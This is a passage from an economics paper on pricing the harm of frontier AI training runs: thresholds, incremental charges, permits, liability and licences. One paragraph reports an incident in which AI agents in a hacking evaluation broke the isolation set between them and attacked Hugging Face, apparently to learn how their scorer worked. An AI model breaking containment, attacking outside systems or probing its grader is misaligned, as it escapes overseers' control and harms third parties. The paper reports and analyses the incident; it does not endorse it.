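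Evidence on harm itself is limited. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls of US adults in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5. The polls covered only a few months and surveyed individuals, so they provide little evidence about attacks on companies or about events later in the year.

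The most plausible source of a sharp bend in the curve is AI that speeds up its own development. A run that reached this point would make later runs happen sooner, and part of their harm would count as its own. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling about every month, though usage may grow much faster than the research itself. In April, Epoch AI had judged that AI's benefits to research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The index could keep rising in a straight line while AI sped up its own development, because it measures how models perform on tests, not how quickly the next model arrives.

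If the location of such a threshold is unknown, expected harm is still a smooth function of a run's size, but the run may be far from marginal. Suppose crossing the threshold would cause a loss of 100. The largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without crossing it. The regulator thinks the threshold lies between that level and 10,000 times as much, with each doubling equally likely to contain it. A developer now plans a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is one year's growth at the recent pace. The run has a 17.5% chance of crossing the threshold, so it adds expected harm of 17.5.

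A price per operation can equal the expected marginal damage of the next operation and still charge the developer an amount far from the harm that the run adds. Just above the old record, expected marginal damage is 2.17 for every 10²⁶ FLOP, and at that price the developer would pay 43.4 for the compute beyond the record. Once the run is complete, expected marginal damage has fallen to 0.43, and at that price the developer would pay 8.7.

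### The size of one run

Counts of large models make the second premise look reasonable. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that might have reached that level. The EU's AI Act uses the same level to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

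But the runs differ greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of 25 of the 33 models, for a total of about 1.24 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Grok 3 accounts for 4.6 × 10²⁶, or 37% of that. The total is rough, because it leaves out eight models, some of which may be large, and because Epoch AI inferred many of the figures from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

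Fast growth in training compute makes the newest run large relative to earlier ones. If a developer trains one model a year and each uses five times as much compute as the last, the newest uses four times as much as all its predecessors together.

The marginality ratio estimates the error from charging a whole action at the price set before it. If damage were half the square of total compute, the ratio would be half the proportional increase in the total. Grok 3 added 59% to the compute of the other 24 models, which gives an error of about 30%, compared with 0.05% for the power station in the earlier example. If five developers train models of the same size at the same time, each adds about 19%, for an error of about 10%. In the example with the unknown threshold, the ratio is −2, which is too far from zero for the formula to work as an approximation, since it would give a negative harm.

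A run looks much smaller when measured against the resources of the leading developers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists as known, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At a quarter of their peak speed, OpenAI's chips would complete a run of that size in roughly two weeks. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the AI compute operating worldwide, and the five best-resourced developers together probably accounted for less than half.

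The final run is also a small part of the budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the cost of the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

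These comparisons show only that a run is a small expense, which does not determine whether it is marginal. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs one data centre could complete each month. A GPT-4-scale run is now small because the frontier has moved past it. The next frontier run may be just as affordable and still raise the highest level of capability anyone has reached.

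A training run is less lumpy than a steel furnace. The developer chooses its size in advance and can train for longer or shorter, so a price per operation can affect its size. Other uses for the chips still constrain that choice. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months in early 2025, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

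To calculate the ratio, a regulator would need to know how large the latest runs are, and developers publish less about this than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the most capable systems as the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding training code, the size of the training data and the number of parameters.

### Whether someone else would train the same model

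The evidence on replacement comes mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Comparing them with the best closed models shows how long followers take to reach a level the leaders have already reached. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the lag in days on December 3, 2026. Epoch AI measured it on its own index, and *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported a figure for Chinese developers from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

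| Follower and measure | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), overall score | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, overall score | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026, capability index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
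| Best open-weight model in October 2026, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| China, most dangerous cyber abilities | 6 to 12 months | Amodei, in Axios |

The lag is shorter on public tests of general ability than on private tests and dangerous skills. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so public scores probably make followers look closer than they are. Amodei leads a competitor of the Chinese companies, but his range includes Epoch AI's figure for cyber skills. Half a year is therefore a better estimate than three months for the harms that matter most here.

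Even when the lag is short, the leader adds some harm by hastening it, though it does not cause all of it. Suppose a new model does 2 units of harm a month to other people, for instance through fraud, until better defences make it harmless on a fixed date three years later. The total harm is 72 units. If a rival would have trained the same model three months later, the first developer added 6 units. If the lag is ten months, it added 20.

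The result depends on what determines when the defences are ready. If they are always ready three years after the first such model appears, the leader only moves the same 72 of harm three months earlier. At a discount rate of 5% a year, this adds about 0.9 of harm. A run that leaves defenders less time to prepare therefore does much more harm than one that only makes them start sooner.

A deeper problem with using the lag to measure replaceability is that it shows how long followers take when they have a leader to follow. According to Epoch AI, followers learn from researchers who change jobs and gossip. News of a breakthrough also shows rivals that it is possible, so they put their effort into repeating it. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with much less compute.

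Followers can also train on the leader's output, a practice often called distillation. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's report that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Distillation works less well for smaller models. DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, while models trained on its output reached 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

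Without the leader's model, the rival would not have had these shortcuts and might have needed a year instead of three months. In the fraud example, the leader would then have added 24 instead of 6. The lag therefore understates the leader's contribution, and benchmark charts don't show by how much.

The strength of this effect is uncertain. Denain and Wu expected companies that copy to spend less on experiments and a larger share on final runs, which is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai. They drew no conclusion from three companies. Epoch AI judged that followers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot make up the whole difference, and that leaders could withhold their strongest models.

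The nearest replacement for a leading developer's run may be another leader's run rather than a follower's. SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, and even at a quarter of its peak speed, that fleet could have completed a run the size of Grok 4 in about 38 days. Hardware would therefore not have stopped any of the five from taking another's place. Whether one would have done so depends on its plans, and the evidence on how rivals respond is weak.

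### What developers mean by marginal risk

In AI policy, "marginal risk" usually means incremental damage, not marginal damage. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used the term for the risk an open model adds to the risk already posed by closed models and older tools such as web search. They asked analysts to describe existing risks and defences before looking for evidence of an increase. They found that research at the time was not good enough to establish an increase in risk from misuses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

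Leading developers have since written the idea into their own safety rules to address what one company should do if another is careless. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a system with highly dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

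Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. If another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would be adding little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy to separate the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. Google DeepMind, in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, likewise presented some measures as recommendations to the industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did.

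The reasoning is sound for a single company. A safeguard that stops criminals from using one model achieves little if they can use an equally capable model that lacks the safeguard. But every developer can reason this way and excuse itself by pointing at the others. In the earlier example, where two developers tied for the lead, neither added any risk given the other's presence, although the risk from both together was 20%.

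A baseline that moves with each release makes this worse. Suppose a company accepts any release that adds no more than 2 percentage points to the existing chance of catastrophe. If ten developers each release a model with an independent 2% risk, every release passes, but together they bring the chance of catastrophe to about 18%. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival prevents two companies from undercutting each other, but it still ties the required standard to the least careful developer.

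A training run's marginal contribution depends largely on whether the baseline is the models that already exist or those that would exist anyway. If each developer pays for the harm it adds to what already exists, the charges add up to the full expected harm. In the earlier example of five independent 10% risks, that total is 41, with charges set in order of arrival. If each developer can instead subtract the harm a rival would soon have caused, each may pay almost nothing. The developers' clauses mostly use the first baseline, since they apply once a rival has acted or is about to, but the usual argument for racing relies on the second.

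### Training, testing and use

The fourth premise treats the training run as the source of the harm. Training is a necessary step, but a model that is only stored harms nobody. Its effects depend on later training, how the developer uses it internally, and who else can use it.

Later training can matter as much as the original run. Epoch AI's list of large models counts variants of one base model as a single model, and it gives no compute estimate for o1 or its successor o3, which were probably built on a model at least as capable as the earlier GPT-4o. Much of the advance since 2024 came from this kind of further training. A charge on the original run alone would not have covered that training and would have given developers a reason to move compute to later stages.

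The boundaries of a run are also easy to manipulate. Sammet and Wale chose a tax proportional to the amount of training data partly because the total bill would be the same however a developer divided the training into steps. They also worried about fees that rise steeply with the number of parameters. In their example, a model that the regulator considers dangerous would carry a fee of $1 trillion. If a developer then reached the same ability with half the parameters, a proportional fee would still be $500 billion, while a steep one might fall by a factor of a million. This is a good practical reason for a linear charge, even if the true damage curve is not linear.

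Internal use of a model can do harm before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in an evaluation of their hacking skills, using several models, one of them unreleased and internal. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

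That attack came from neither a training run nor a customer, and its size depended on how many copies were running at once. OpenAI has also described earlier incidents during training, so a run can do harm directly. But the growth of AI use suggests that more of the harm may come from running models. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and running models for users. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

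The choice of which activity to tax also determines who has to change their behaviour. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of data centres that raise their neighbours' electricity bills. A tax on a data centre's electricity use encourages it to use less, whereas a tax on the capacity it reserves encourages steadier demand. The tax could fall on developers, companies that deploy AI or data centre owners. Electricity is easy to meter, but it is hard to decide how much of it to attribute to AI.

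The training developer is clearly the right party to charge in one situation, when it publishes a model's weights. It can then no longer control or meter their use, and a charge on users would have to reach anyone with a copy. Publication is therefore the last point at which a single party can be charged for the harm. Even here, a charge on publication fits better than a charge on training, because a developer may train a model and keep it closed.

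### What the developer should pay

The choice between these views changes the charge by a factor of hundreds. Suppose a rival trains a second model the same size as the earlier run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which has a 17.5% chance of crossing a threshold with a loss of 100. Whether the threshold is crossed depends only on the largest amount of compute anyone has used.

| How the regulator sets the charge | First developer pays | Second developer pays |
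|---|---|---|
| Price per operation, measured before either run | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Price per operation, measured after the first run | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Harm added to what already exists | 17.5 | 0 |
| Harm added, if the rival would have trained its model three months later anyway | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row applies the replacement argument, so it counts only the cost of bringing the loss forward by three months, discounted at 5% a year. As in the earlier example of an untaxed rival, the argument is weak if the regulator can charge both developers.

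A frontier training run is a marginal contribution when its developer is well behind the leaders and the model adds to harms that simply accumulate. A constant charge is then right, though for harms such as fraud it should fall on use rather than training.

For frontier runs, the evidence goes against the argument. Such runs are few, each may be larger than everything before it, and how fast others follow depends partly on the leader. The charge should therefore depend on how far a run goes beyond the best existing model, and the charge for a similar model that follows should be small. Setting the charge requires estimating where the threshold lies, which nobody can do with confidence. If the regulator thought the threshold lay within 100 times the largest run so far instead of 10,000 times, the same run would have a 35% chance of crossing it, and the charge would double.

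A charge on training targets the wrong activity when the harm comes from testing or use. It could make OpenAI pay for training the models behind the July attack, but the charge would have been the same whether the company launched ten agents that week or tens of thousands.

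## Charges and rules that do not depend on convexity

A charge that depends on how far a training run goes beyond the best existing model is one case of an incremental charge. Under such a charge, each actor pays total harm with its activity minus total harm without it. If other people already emit o units and D is the damage function, a firm that emits z units pays

T(z) = D(o + z) − D(o).

If B(z) is the firm's gain, it keeps B(z) − D(o + z) + D(o) after paying. The last term, the harm that others do anyway, does not change with z. The amount that is best for the firm is therefore also best for society, provided the others' choices stay the same. This holds whatever the shape of the curves, even if damage jumps or levels off or the firm has a fixed cost.

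### Charging for all the harm

The steel mill beside the laundry would pay 10 for each of its first 4 units of smoke and nothing for the rest.

| Smoke | Charge | Mill keeps if it gains 3 a unit | Mill keeps if it gains 8 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | −14 | −4 |
| 4 | 40 | −28 | −8 |
| 8 | 40 | −16 | 24 |
| 12 | 40 | −4 | 56 |

The mill that gains 3 a unit emits nothing, because the 36 it would gain from emitting 12 units is less than the charge of 40. The mill that gains 8 a unit emits 12 units, because its gain of 96 exceeds the charge. Both choices are best for society, and neither depends on the mill's starting level of emissions, since the charges do not change when the laundry closes.

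The full schedule also does better than a flat fee of 40 for permission to emit. Suppose a mill gains 12 from each of its first 2 units of smoke and nothing from further units. Its gain of 24 exceeds the harm of 20, so it should emit 2 units. It would do so under the schedule, but under the flat fee it would emit nothing, because the fee exceeds its gain.

The charge also keeps open the firm with a fixed cost of 20, which would shut down under a Pigouvian price. At 5 units, the firm pays the actual damage of 12.5 instead of 25, and its remaining profit of 5 equals society's net gain.

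To set these charges, the regulator must know the damage curve from zero up to the largest amount the firm might choose, but not the firm's gain. A Pigouvian price requires less knowledge of the curve, but the regulator must also know about the firm's gain to identify the best outcome before measuring the slope there. The incremental charge does not solve the problem of the missing victim. If the laundry has closed or never opened, someone must still estimate what it would have earned in clean air. If the estimate is 35 when the true figure is 40, the mill that gains 36 will operate, at a loss to society of 4.

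Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) give the same rule for harm that several people cause together, such as a plant's manager and the executives who decide its safety policy. Each should be liable for the incremental harm from their own actions.

### Several polluters at once

The incremental charge gives one actor the right incentive when the others' emissions are fixed. Suppose two mills stand beside the laundry and each can emit 6 units, worth 3 each. If neither emits, the first to start would pay 40 for a gain of 18, so neither starts. If both emit, the laundry would stay closed even if one mill stopped, so each mill pays nothing and continues, although their combined gain of 36 is less than the laundry's 40. If each unit is worth 4 instead, both mills should emit, since 48 exceeds 40. But if neither is already emitting, neither will pay 40 for a gain of 24. Like the five training runs, the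 mills can get stuck at the worse of two stable outcomes.

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after three economists, avoids this by choosing everyone's activity together.

1. Each participant reports what every possible outcome is worth to it.
2. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest reported total.
3. Each participant pays the loss that its presence causes the others, which is the best total they could have had without it minus what they get in the chosen outcome.

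With one mill that gains 96, the mill pays 40, the same as the incremental charge. With two mills that gain 24 each, the organiser compares their total gain of 48 with 40 and chooses smoke. Without the first mill, the others would have had clean air, worth 40. With it, they have the second mill's gain of 24. The first mill therefore pays the difference, 16, and keeps 8. The second mill also pays 16 and keeps 8.

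A participant acting alone does best to report truthfully, because its report affects which outcome the organiser chooses but not what it pays for that outcome. A mill with a gain of 18 could claim 40 to bring about the smoke, but it would then pay 40 − 18 = 22, which is more than it gains.

The mechanism also has weaknesses. When the two mills gain 24 each, they pay 32 in total, which is too little to cover the laundry's loss of 40. If clean air wins, the laundry has to pay for what the mills give up. This resembles an old suggestion by Coase, quoted in *The role of taxes and zoning in the effective control of pollution* (Hochman and Rausser, 1990), that if a factory owner pays for the damage, the residents should pay the factory's cost of avoiding it.

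Collusion is a greater danger. If two mills with gains of 18 both claim 40, neither report changes the outcome given the other, so both mills emit and pay nothing. The simple incremental charge has the same problem. Relying on such a mechanism would be risky in an industry with only a few frontier developers.

### Prices that change with quantity

An incremental charge is a nonlinear price, meaning that the bill is not proportional to the amount. Chavas (2025), in *Production Economics and Efficiency*, argues that such prices can be necessary whenever technology is nonconvex, whether because of fixed costs or because specialising makes producers more productive. Competitive markets can then be inefficient because they charge everyone a uniform price. Chavas is particularly concerned about environmental management, where uniform prices can lead producers to specialise too much.

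In the example of ten firms with a fixed cost of 52 each and a threshold at 100 units, no tax per unit could keep all ten open at 10 units each. A charge of 3 on each unit beyond a firm's first 10 would do so. A firm that emits 10 units gains 70, pays its fixed cost and keeps 18. Another unit would be worth less than 2, so the firm stops at 10, and total emissions stay at 100.

For these firms, the schedule with free units is also safer than an incremental charge. If all ten emitted 12 units, no single firm could bring the total below 108, so each would owe nothing under an incremental charge and would have no reason to cut. Under the schedule with free units, a firm's charge does not depend on what the other firms do, but the regulator must know how many firms there should be and how much each should emit.

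Nonlinear prices also give firms a reason to change their boundaries. A firm that registers as two companies would get 20 free units. The charge for smoke near the laundry falls to zero after 4 units, so the two mills could merge and pay the 40 once. If their units are worth 4 each, the merger benefits society by bringing about the better outcome, which neither mill would start alone.

### One rate when demand is unknown

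Sometimes a regulator knows the harm an activity does but not what the activity is worth to the people who do it. Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan (2021), in *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes*, study how badly a tax can perform in that case. In their model, a very large number of people each choose between a shared resource, such as a road, and a costlier alternative. Use of the resource harms everyone. The regulator can vary the tax with the share of people who use the resource, but must set the schedule without knowing what the alternative costs each person.

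Their measure is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost to society at the worst equilibrium divided by the cost at the best outcome. If marginal damage always rises, a Pigouvian tax gives the ideal value of 1. If the damage function can have any rising shape, the ratio has no upper limit under any tax schedule, Pigouvian or not.

A flat tax equal to the geometric mean of the highest and lowest marginal damage keeps the price of anarchy at or below √H, where H is the ratio of the highest to the lowest. No schedule can guarantee less. The worst case for the Pigouvian tax grows in proportion to H.

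The upper limit follows from setting the tax at √(mM), where marginal damage lies between m and M and H = M/m. If too many people use the road, each extra user does harm of at most M and avoids an alternative that would have cost at least √(mM). If too few use it, each person who stays away pays at most √(mM) for the alternative and avoids doing harm of at least m. In either case, the cost is at most √H times the cost at the best outcome.

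Suppose marginal damage is 100 for the first 1% of users and 1 for everyone else, and the alternative to driving costs each person 99. If everyone uses the road, the cost per person is 1.99. But under a Pigouvian tax, an empty road can stay empty, because the first user would have to pay 100. Everyone then bears a cost of 99, about 50 times the minimum. A flat tax of 10 fills the road. But if the alternative costs 9.9, the same tax keeps everyone off the road, and the cost is about five times the minimum.

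Whatever the exact shape of the damage, a flat rate at the geometric mean of the highest and lowest marginal damage charges an action between 1/√H and √H times the harm it does, where H is the ratio of the highest to the lowest. This limit is no help with the laundry or with a known threshold, because marginal damage there falls to zero and H is infinite. It is more useful for the frontier run that used five times as much compute as the previous record. Expected marginal damage fell to a fifth of its starting value over that run, so H was 5 and the error could not exceed a factor of 2.24. A flat rate of 0.97 for every 10²⁶ FLOP would charge the developer 19.4 for an expected harm of 17.5, compared with 43.4 at the price before the run and 8.7 at the price after it. For runs of up to 100 times the record, the limit would be a factor of 10.

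### Limits on the total

A cap with tradable permits does not require an estimate of marginal damage. As in Bergstrom's ticket scheme, though, it works well only if the regulator has chosen a suitable total and the harm depends on that total alone.

Permits have a further advantage over taxes when cleaning up becomes cheaper as a firm does more of it. Suppose ten firms emit 10 units each and that cutting a further unit costs 8 − 0.8a, where a is the amount a firm has already cut. Cutting all 10 units costs a firm 40, an average of 4 a unit. Because each further unit costs less to cut, a firm facing a tax cuts everything or nothing. No firm acts if the rate is below 4, every firm does if it is above 4, and at exactly 4 any number of firms might clean up. To halve emissions, the regulator can issue 50 permits. They trade at 4, five firms clean up completely, and the other five buy the permits.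 This costs 200, compared with 300 if every firm cut half.

*Second-Best Environmental Policy and Nonconvexities* similarly concludes, in general terms, that taxes may give the wrong incentives in such cases although tradable permits do not. Even where a tax works, its rate should follow the average cost of abatement, not the marginal cost. In the example, a regulator who based the tax on the cost of the last unit cut would set it close to zero, and nobody would clean up.

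Trading becomes harder if a unit of pollution does more harm in one place than in another. The regulator can then use trading ratios, which require some sources to hold more permits per unit than others. *Efficient Pollution Regulation* recommends ratios based on each source's marginal damage, but it estimates that the marginal damage from nitrogen oxides is negative in many heavily populated counties, where small cuts can raise ozone. A comment on the paper argues that the resulting nonconvexities make these ratios lead to unattractive outcomes that are unlikely to be efficient. A negative ratio would reward a plant for emitting more, even if a large enough cut would clean the air.

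### Spreading or concentrating the harm

If harm stays near its source, a regulator can decide where it falls. Suppose three valleys each have a laundry that loses 10 per unit of smoke up to 4 units, at which point it closes, and that mills must emit 12 units somewhere. Spreading the smoke evenly closes all three laundries and causes harm of 120, while putting it all in one valley closes one laundry and causes harm of 40.

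| Damage in each valley from z units | 4 units in each valley | 12 units in one valley |
|---|---|---|
| 10z up to 40, then no more | 120 | 40 |
| z²/2 | 24 | 72 |
| none up to 5 units, then 40 | 0 | 40 |

Concentrating smoke is better when damage flattens as smoke increases, whereas spreading it is better when damage is convex or starts only above a threshold that each valley can stay under. If damage follows an S-curve, the better choice depends on the amount of smoke. Copeland and Taylor (1999), in *Trade, spatial separation, and the environment*, cite Helfand and Rubin's (1994) *Spreading versus Concentrating Damages* for the point that nonconvexity often favours concentrating damage in space.

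Hochman and Rausser applied the idea to a city in which housing and industry can be mixed or separated in any pattern. The best layout depends on how the pollution that reaches residents grows with a factory's emissions. If it grows at an increasing rate, industry and housing should share the same land, and ordinary Pigouvian taxes are enough. If it grows at a decreasing rate, the best city has separate industrial and residential zones, possibly with empty land between them. Pigouvian taxes then fail to put factories in the right places, so the city needs either direct zoning or a tax on each piece of industrial land equal to the damage its pollution causes.

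Hochman and Rausser expected regulators to lack the information to set the right tax, so they recommended finding the zones by trial and error, using land rents as a guide. Rents are useful because they reflect the value of a whole arrangement, not only the effect of the next unit of smoke. But the trials would have to include large changes, since moving a boundary one street at a time could again end at a local optimum.

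Markets sometimes separate incompatible activities without a regulator. In Copeland and Taylor's model, two identical countries can each make factory goods and farm goods, and factory pollution makes farming at home less productive. Without trade, a shortage of farm goods limits how far factories expand. Trade removes that limit, and the countries tend to specialise. Both gain if the world spends a large enough share of its income on factory goods, but one loses if the world spends most of its income on farm goods. Trade between countries that differ can settle into the wrong pattern, with farming in the country whose environment is most resilient to pollution.

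### Liability and licences

Courts have long charged for total harm, usually by awarding damages for what a victim actually lost. The laundry could therefore claim 40 whether the mill sent it 12 units of smoke or a million. Unlike in Arrow's market, it could not sell unlimited smoke rights. Robert Cooter argued in 1980 that the law gets around Starrett's nonconvexity. If one polluter is liable for all the harm it does, regardless of fault, it faces the same bill as under an incremental charge.

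The difference lies in who receives the money. If damages cover the profit a laundry would have earned in clean air, someone could open a second laundry beside the mill and collect 40 without washing anything. Paying the money to the government avoids this and, as Segerson and Tietenberg note, gives the polluter the same incentives. A tax on the polluter alone may still be insufficient. Hochman and Rausser report Mohring and Boyd's argument that it does not necessarily give victims a reason to move when moving becomes the better option.

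Liability also fails if the polluter cannot pay for all the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues examined this for AI in the 2024 version of their paper, in which a developer's payment cannot exceed its revenue. Suppose a product brings in 10 and has a 10% chance of doing harm of 200 to other people. Expected harm is 20, so the developer should not release the product, and under full liability it would not. With its payment capped at 10, the developer expects to pay 10% of 10, or 1, so it releases the product.

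A tax collected before release and equal to the expected harm works even with the cap. It takes the whole revenue of 10, so a developer who also suffers some of the harm prefers not to release. In the model, the cap binds on this tax only for products the regulator would reject anyway. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that such a tax would be hard to enforce, since developers would owe large sums for harms that might never occur.

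Differing beliefs about the risk undermine liability as well as taxes. A developer who puts the chance of harm at 1% would expect to pay 2 under full liability and would release the same product. The regulator cannot simply add a correction for optimism, because the correction would be lower for pessimists, giving every developer a reason to feign pessimism.

The 2025 version of the paper therefore recommends a two-stage licence. In the first stage, the regulator either allows full release or limits the product to a test with a set number of users. After the test, it approves the product or requires the developer to withdraw it. In the model, this licence achieves the best outcome, and no tax proportional to the number of users does. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the scheme to the "regulatory sandbox" that Britain's financial regulator set up in 2015, which let firms try new products on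 limited groups of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea.

In the same model, the best second-stage tax is either zero or the developer's entire revenue, which amounts to approval or refusal. A discontinuous tax that confiscates revenue from any developer who departs from the efficient plan could copy the licence at both stages. The two-stage licence is therefore better than an ordinary tax because it can treat neighbouring quantities completely differently, not because it is a rule rather than a price.

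A licence requires the regulator to estimate the project's benefit as well as its harm, whereas an incremental charge leaves the owner to judge the benefit. But a licensing authority can consider several projects together, so it could license both mills or neither. Another drawback of licensing is that the authority may be unable to keep a promise to be strict. In the 2024 version, the developer also chooses how novel to make the product. The regulator would like to approve only the best design, but once a developer has paid for a riskier one, society may be better off if it is released. Developers who foresee this may choose designs that are too risky.

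### Proposals for AI

Several proposals would apply these instruments to AI. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Christoph proposes capping the compute for high-stakes training runs and letting developers trade permits. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a permit system for the computation used to run AI models, to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. The table compares these with the proposals introduced earlier and with the thresholds in current law.

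| Proposal | What it charges or limits | Harm for which it is right | Needs a valid marginal damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sammet and Wale's data tax | Training data and model size | Proportional to both | Yes as a price, no as a deterrent |
| Christoph's permits | Total compute in large runs, weighted by risk | Depends only on the weighted total | Only for the weights |
| Bornstein and Bedi's permits | Compute for running AI | About the same for each operation | No, but needs a sensible cap |
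| Faivre and Cen's corrective taxes | Electricity use and other activities | Has a slope that the regulator can measure near the best outcome | Yes |
| Faivre and Cen's taxes to raise revenue | Profits, sales and other bases | Any | No |
| Guerreiro and colleagues' licence | Number of users in a test, then release | Any whose total the regulator can estimate | No |
| Compute thresholds | Legal duties above a fixed amount | Large enough above the line to justify the duties | No |

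The data tax resembles a Pigouvian price because it is linear, but its rate is not based on an estimate of harm. In their worked example, Sammet and Wale chose the rate so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text would owe $1 billion, which they put at 200 times the cost of the training run. They wanted to slow progress towards AGI. A tax meant to stop large runs does not require an estimate of marginal damage, but it does require a sound judgement that the runs it stops are not worth their risk.

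If developers paid the tax and kept developing AI, the shape of the tax would matter, and James Lester's objection that followers add less risk than leaders would apply. Lester also doubted that a tax was the right tool. He guessed that no more than 20 firms could meaningfully advance AI, and preferred a rule that nobody may train a model more powerful than the existing ones without permission from an international body. This rule amounts to a licence for each whole project, which suits a market with few firms and large steps.

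Christoph's permits do not require a price for harm, but a cap on total compute controls the risk only if the risk depends on the total. In the earlier example with an unknown danger threshold, the largest run so far had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without crossing it. A cap of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would allow five runs of that size, none of which could cross the threshold, but it would also allow one developer to buy all the permits for a single run, which would have a 17.5% chance of crossing it. Trading moves permits to whoever values them most, and that could well be a developer planning one very large run. Christoph worries about developers who split their work to stay below a threshold, but here the danger comes from pooling compute. A limit on the size of any single run would address it.

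The risk weights share the difficulty of trading ratios, because they are meant to measure how much more harm a unit of compute does at one developer than at another. A fixed weight for each developer cannot account for runs that share a safety method and would fail together. Christoph acknowledges that the analogy with carbon is limited, writing that "Compute is not harm", and presents permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations and incident reporting.

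Bornstein and Bedi's proposal fits its target better because emissions from data centres add up much as other emissions do. They estimate that OpenAI emits about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day by answering 2.5 billion queries. Still, a charge on operations would be less accurate than a charge on emissions, because an operation that runs on coal power does more harm than one that runs on hydropower. How the regulator distributes allowances also matters. In the most common method among the existing carbon markets that Bornstein and Bedi review, a company's free allowance rises with its output. Applied to AI, this method would reward a company for using less compute per query but would not fix the total.

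Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harm, to redistribute its gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. A corrective rate should approximate the marginal external cost, which they concede is often hard to estimate, and they suggest that governments could deliberately set the rate too low and still collect revenue. That is a reasonable precaution when damage is convex, since a low tax is then better than none, but when damage is nonconvex it can be worse, as in the steel and laundry economy, where a modest tax lowered the value of output.

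Taxes that raise money for oversight avoid this problem because their rate does not need to match the harm. They may also be easier to enact. Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

Compute thresholds in current law trigger duties rather than set prices. Under the EU AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The frontier AI laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold only has to mark a size above which the danger justifies the cost of the duties, even if harm does not jump at that point.

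A fixed compute threshold gives a developer whose training run would be slightly above it a reason to shrink the run, but this does little damage if the harm grows smoothly. The more serious weakness is that the largest runs keep growing. At the recent pace of fivefold growth a year, they go from 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, and the threshold comes to cover many developers who are only catching up. That is acceptable for a duty to report incidents, because reports from followers are useful too. But a fixed threshold would be a poor basis for a charge, which should fall mainly on models that set a new record.
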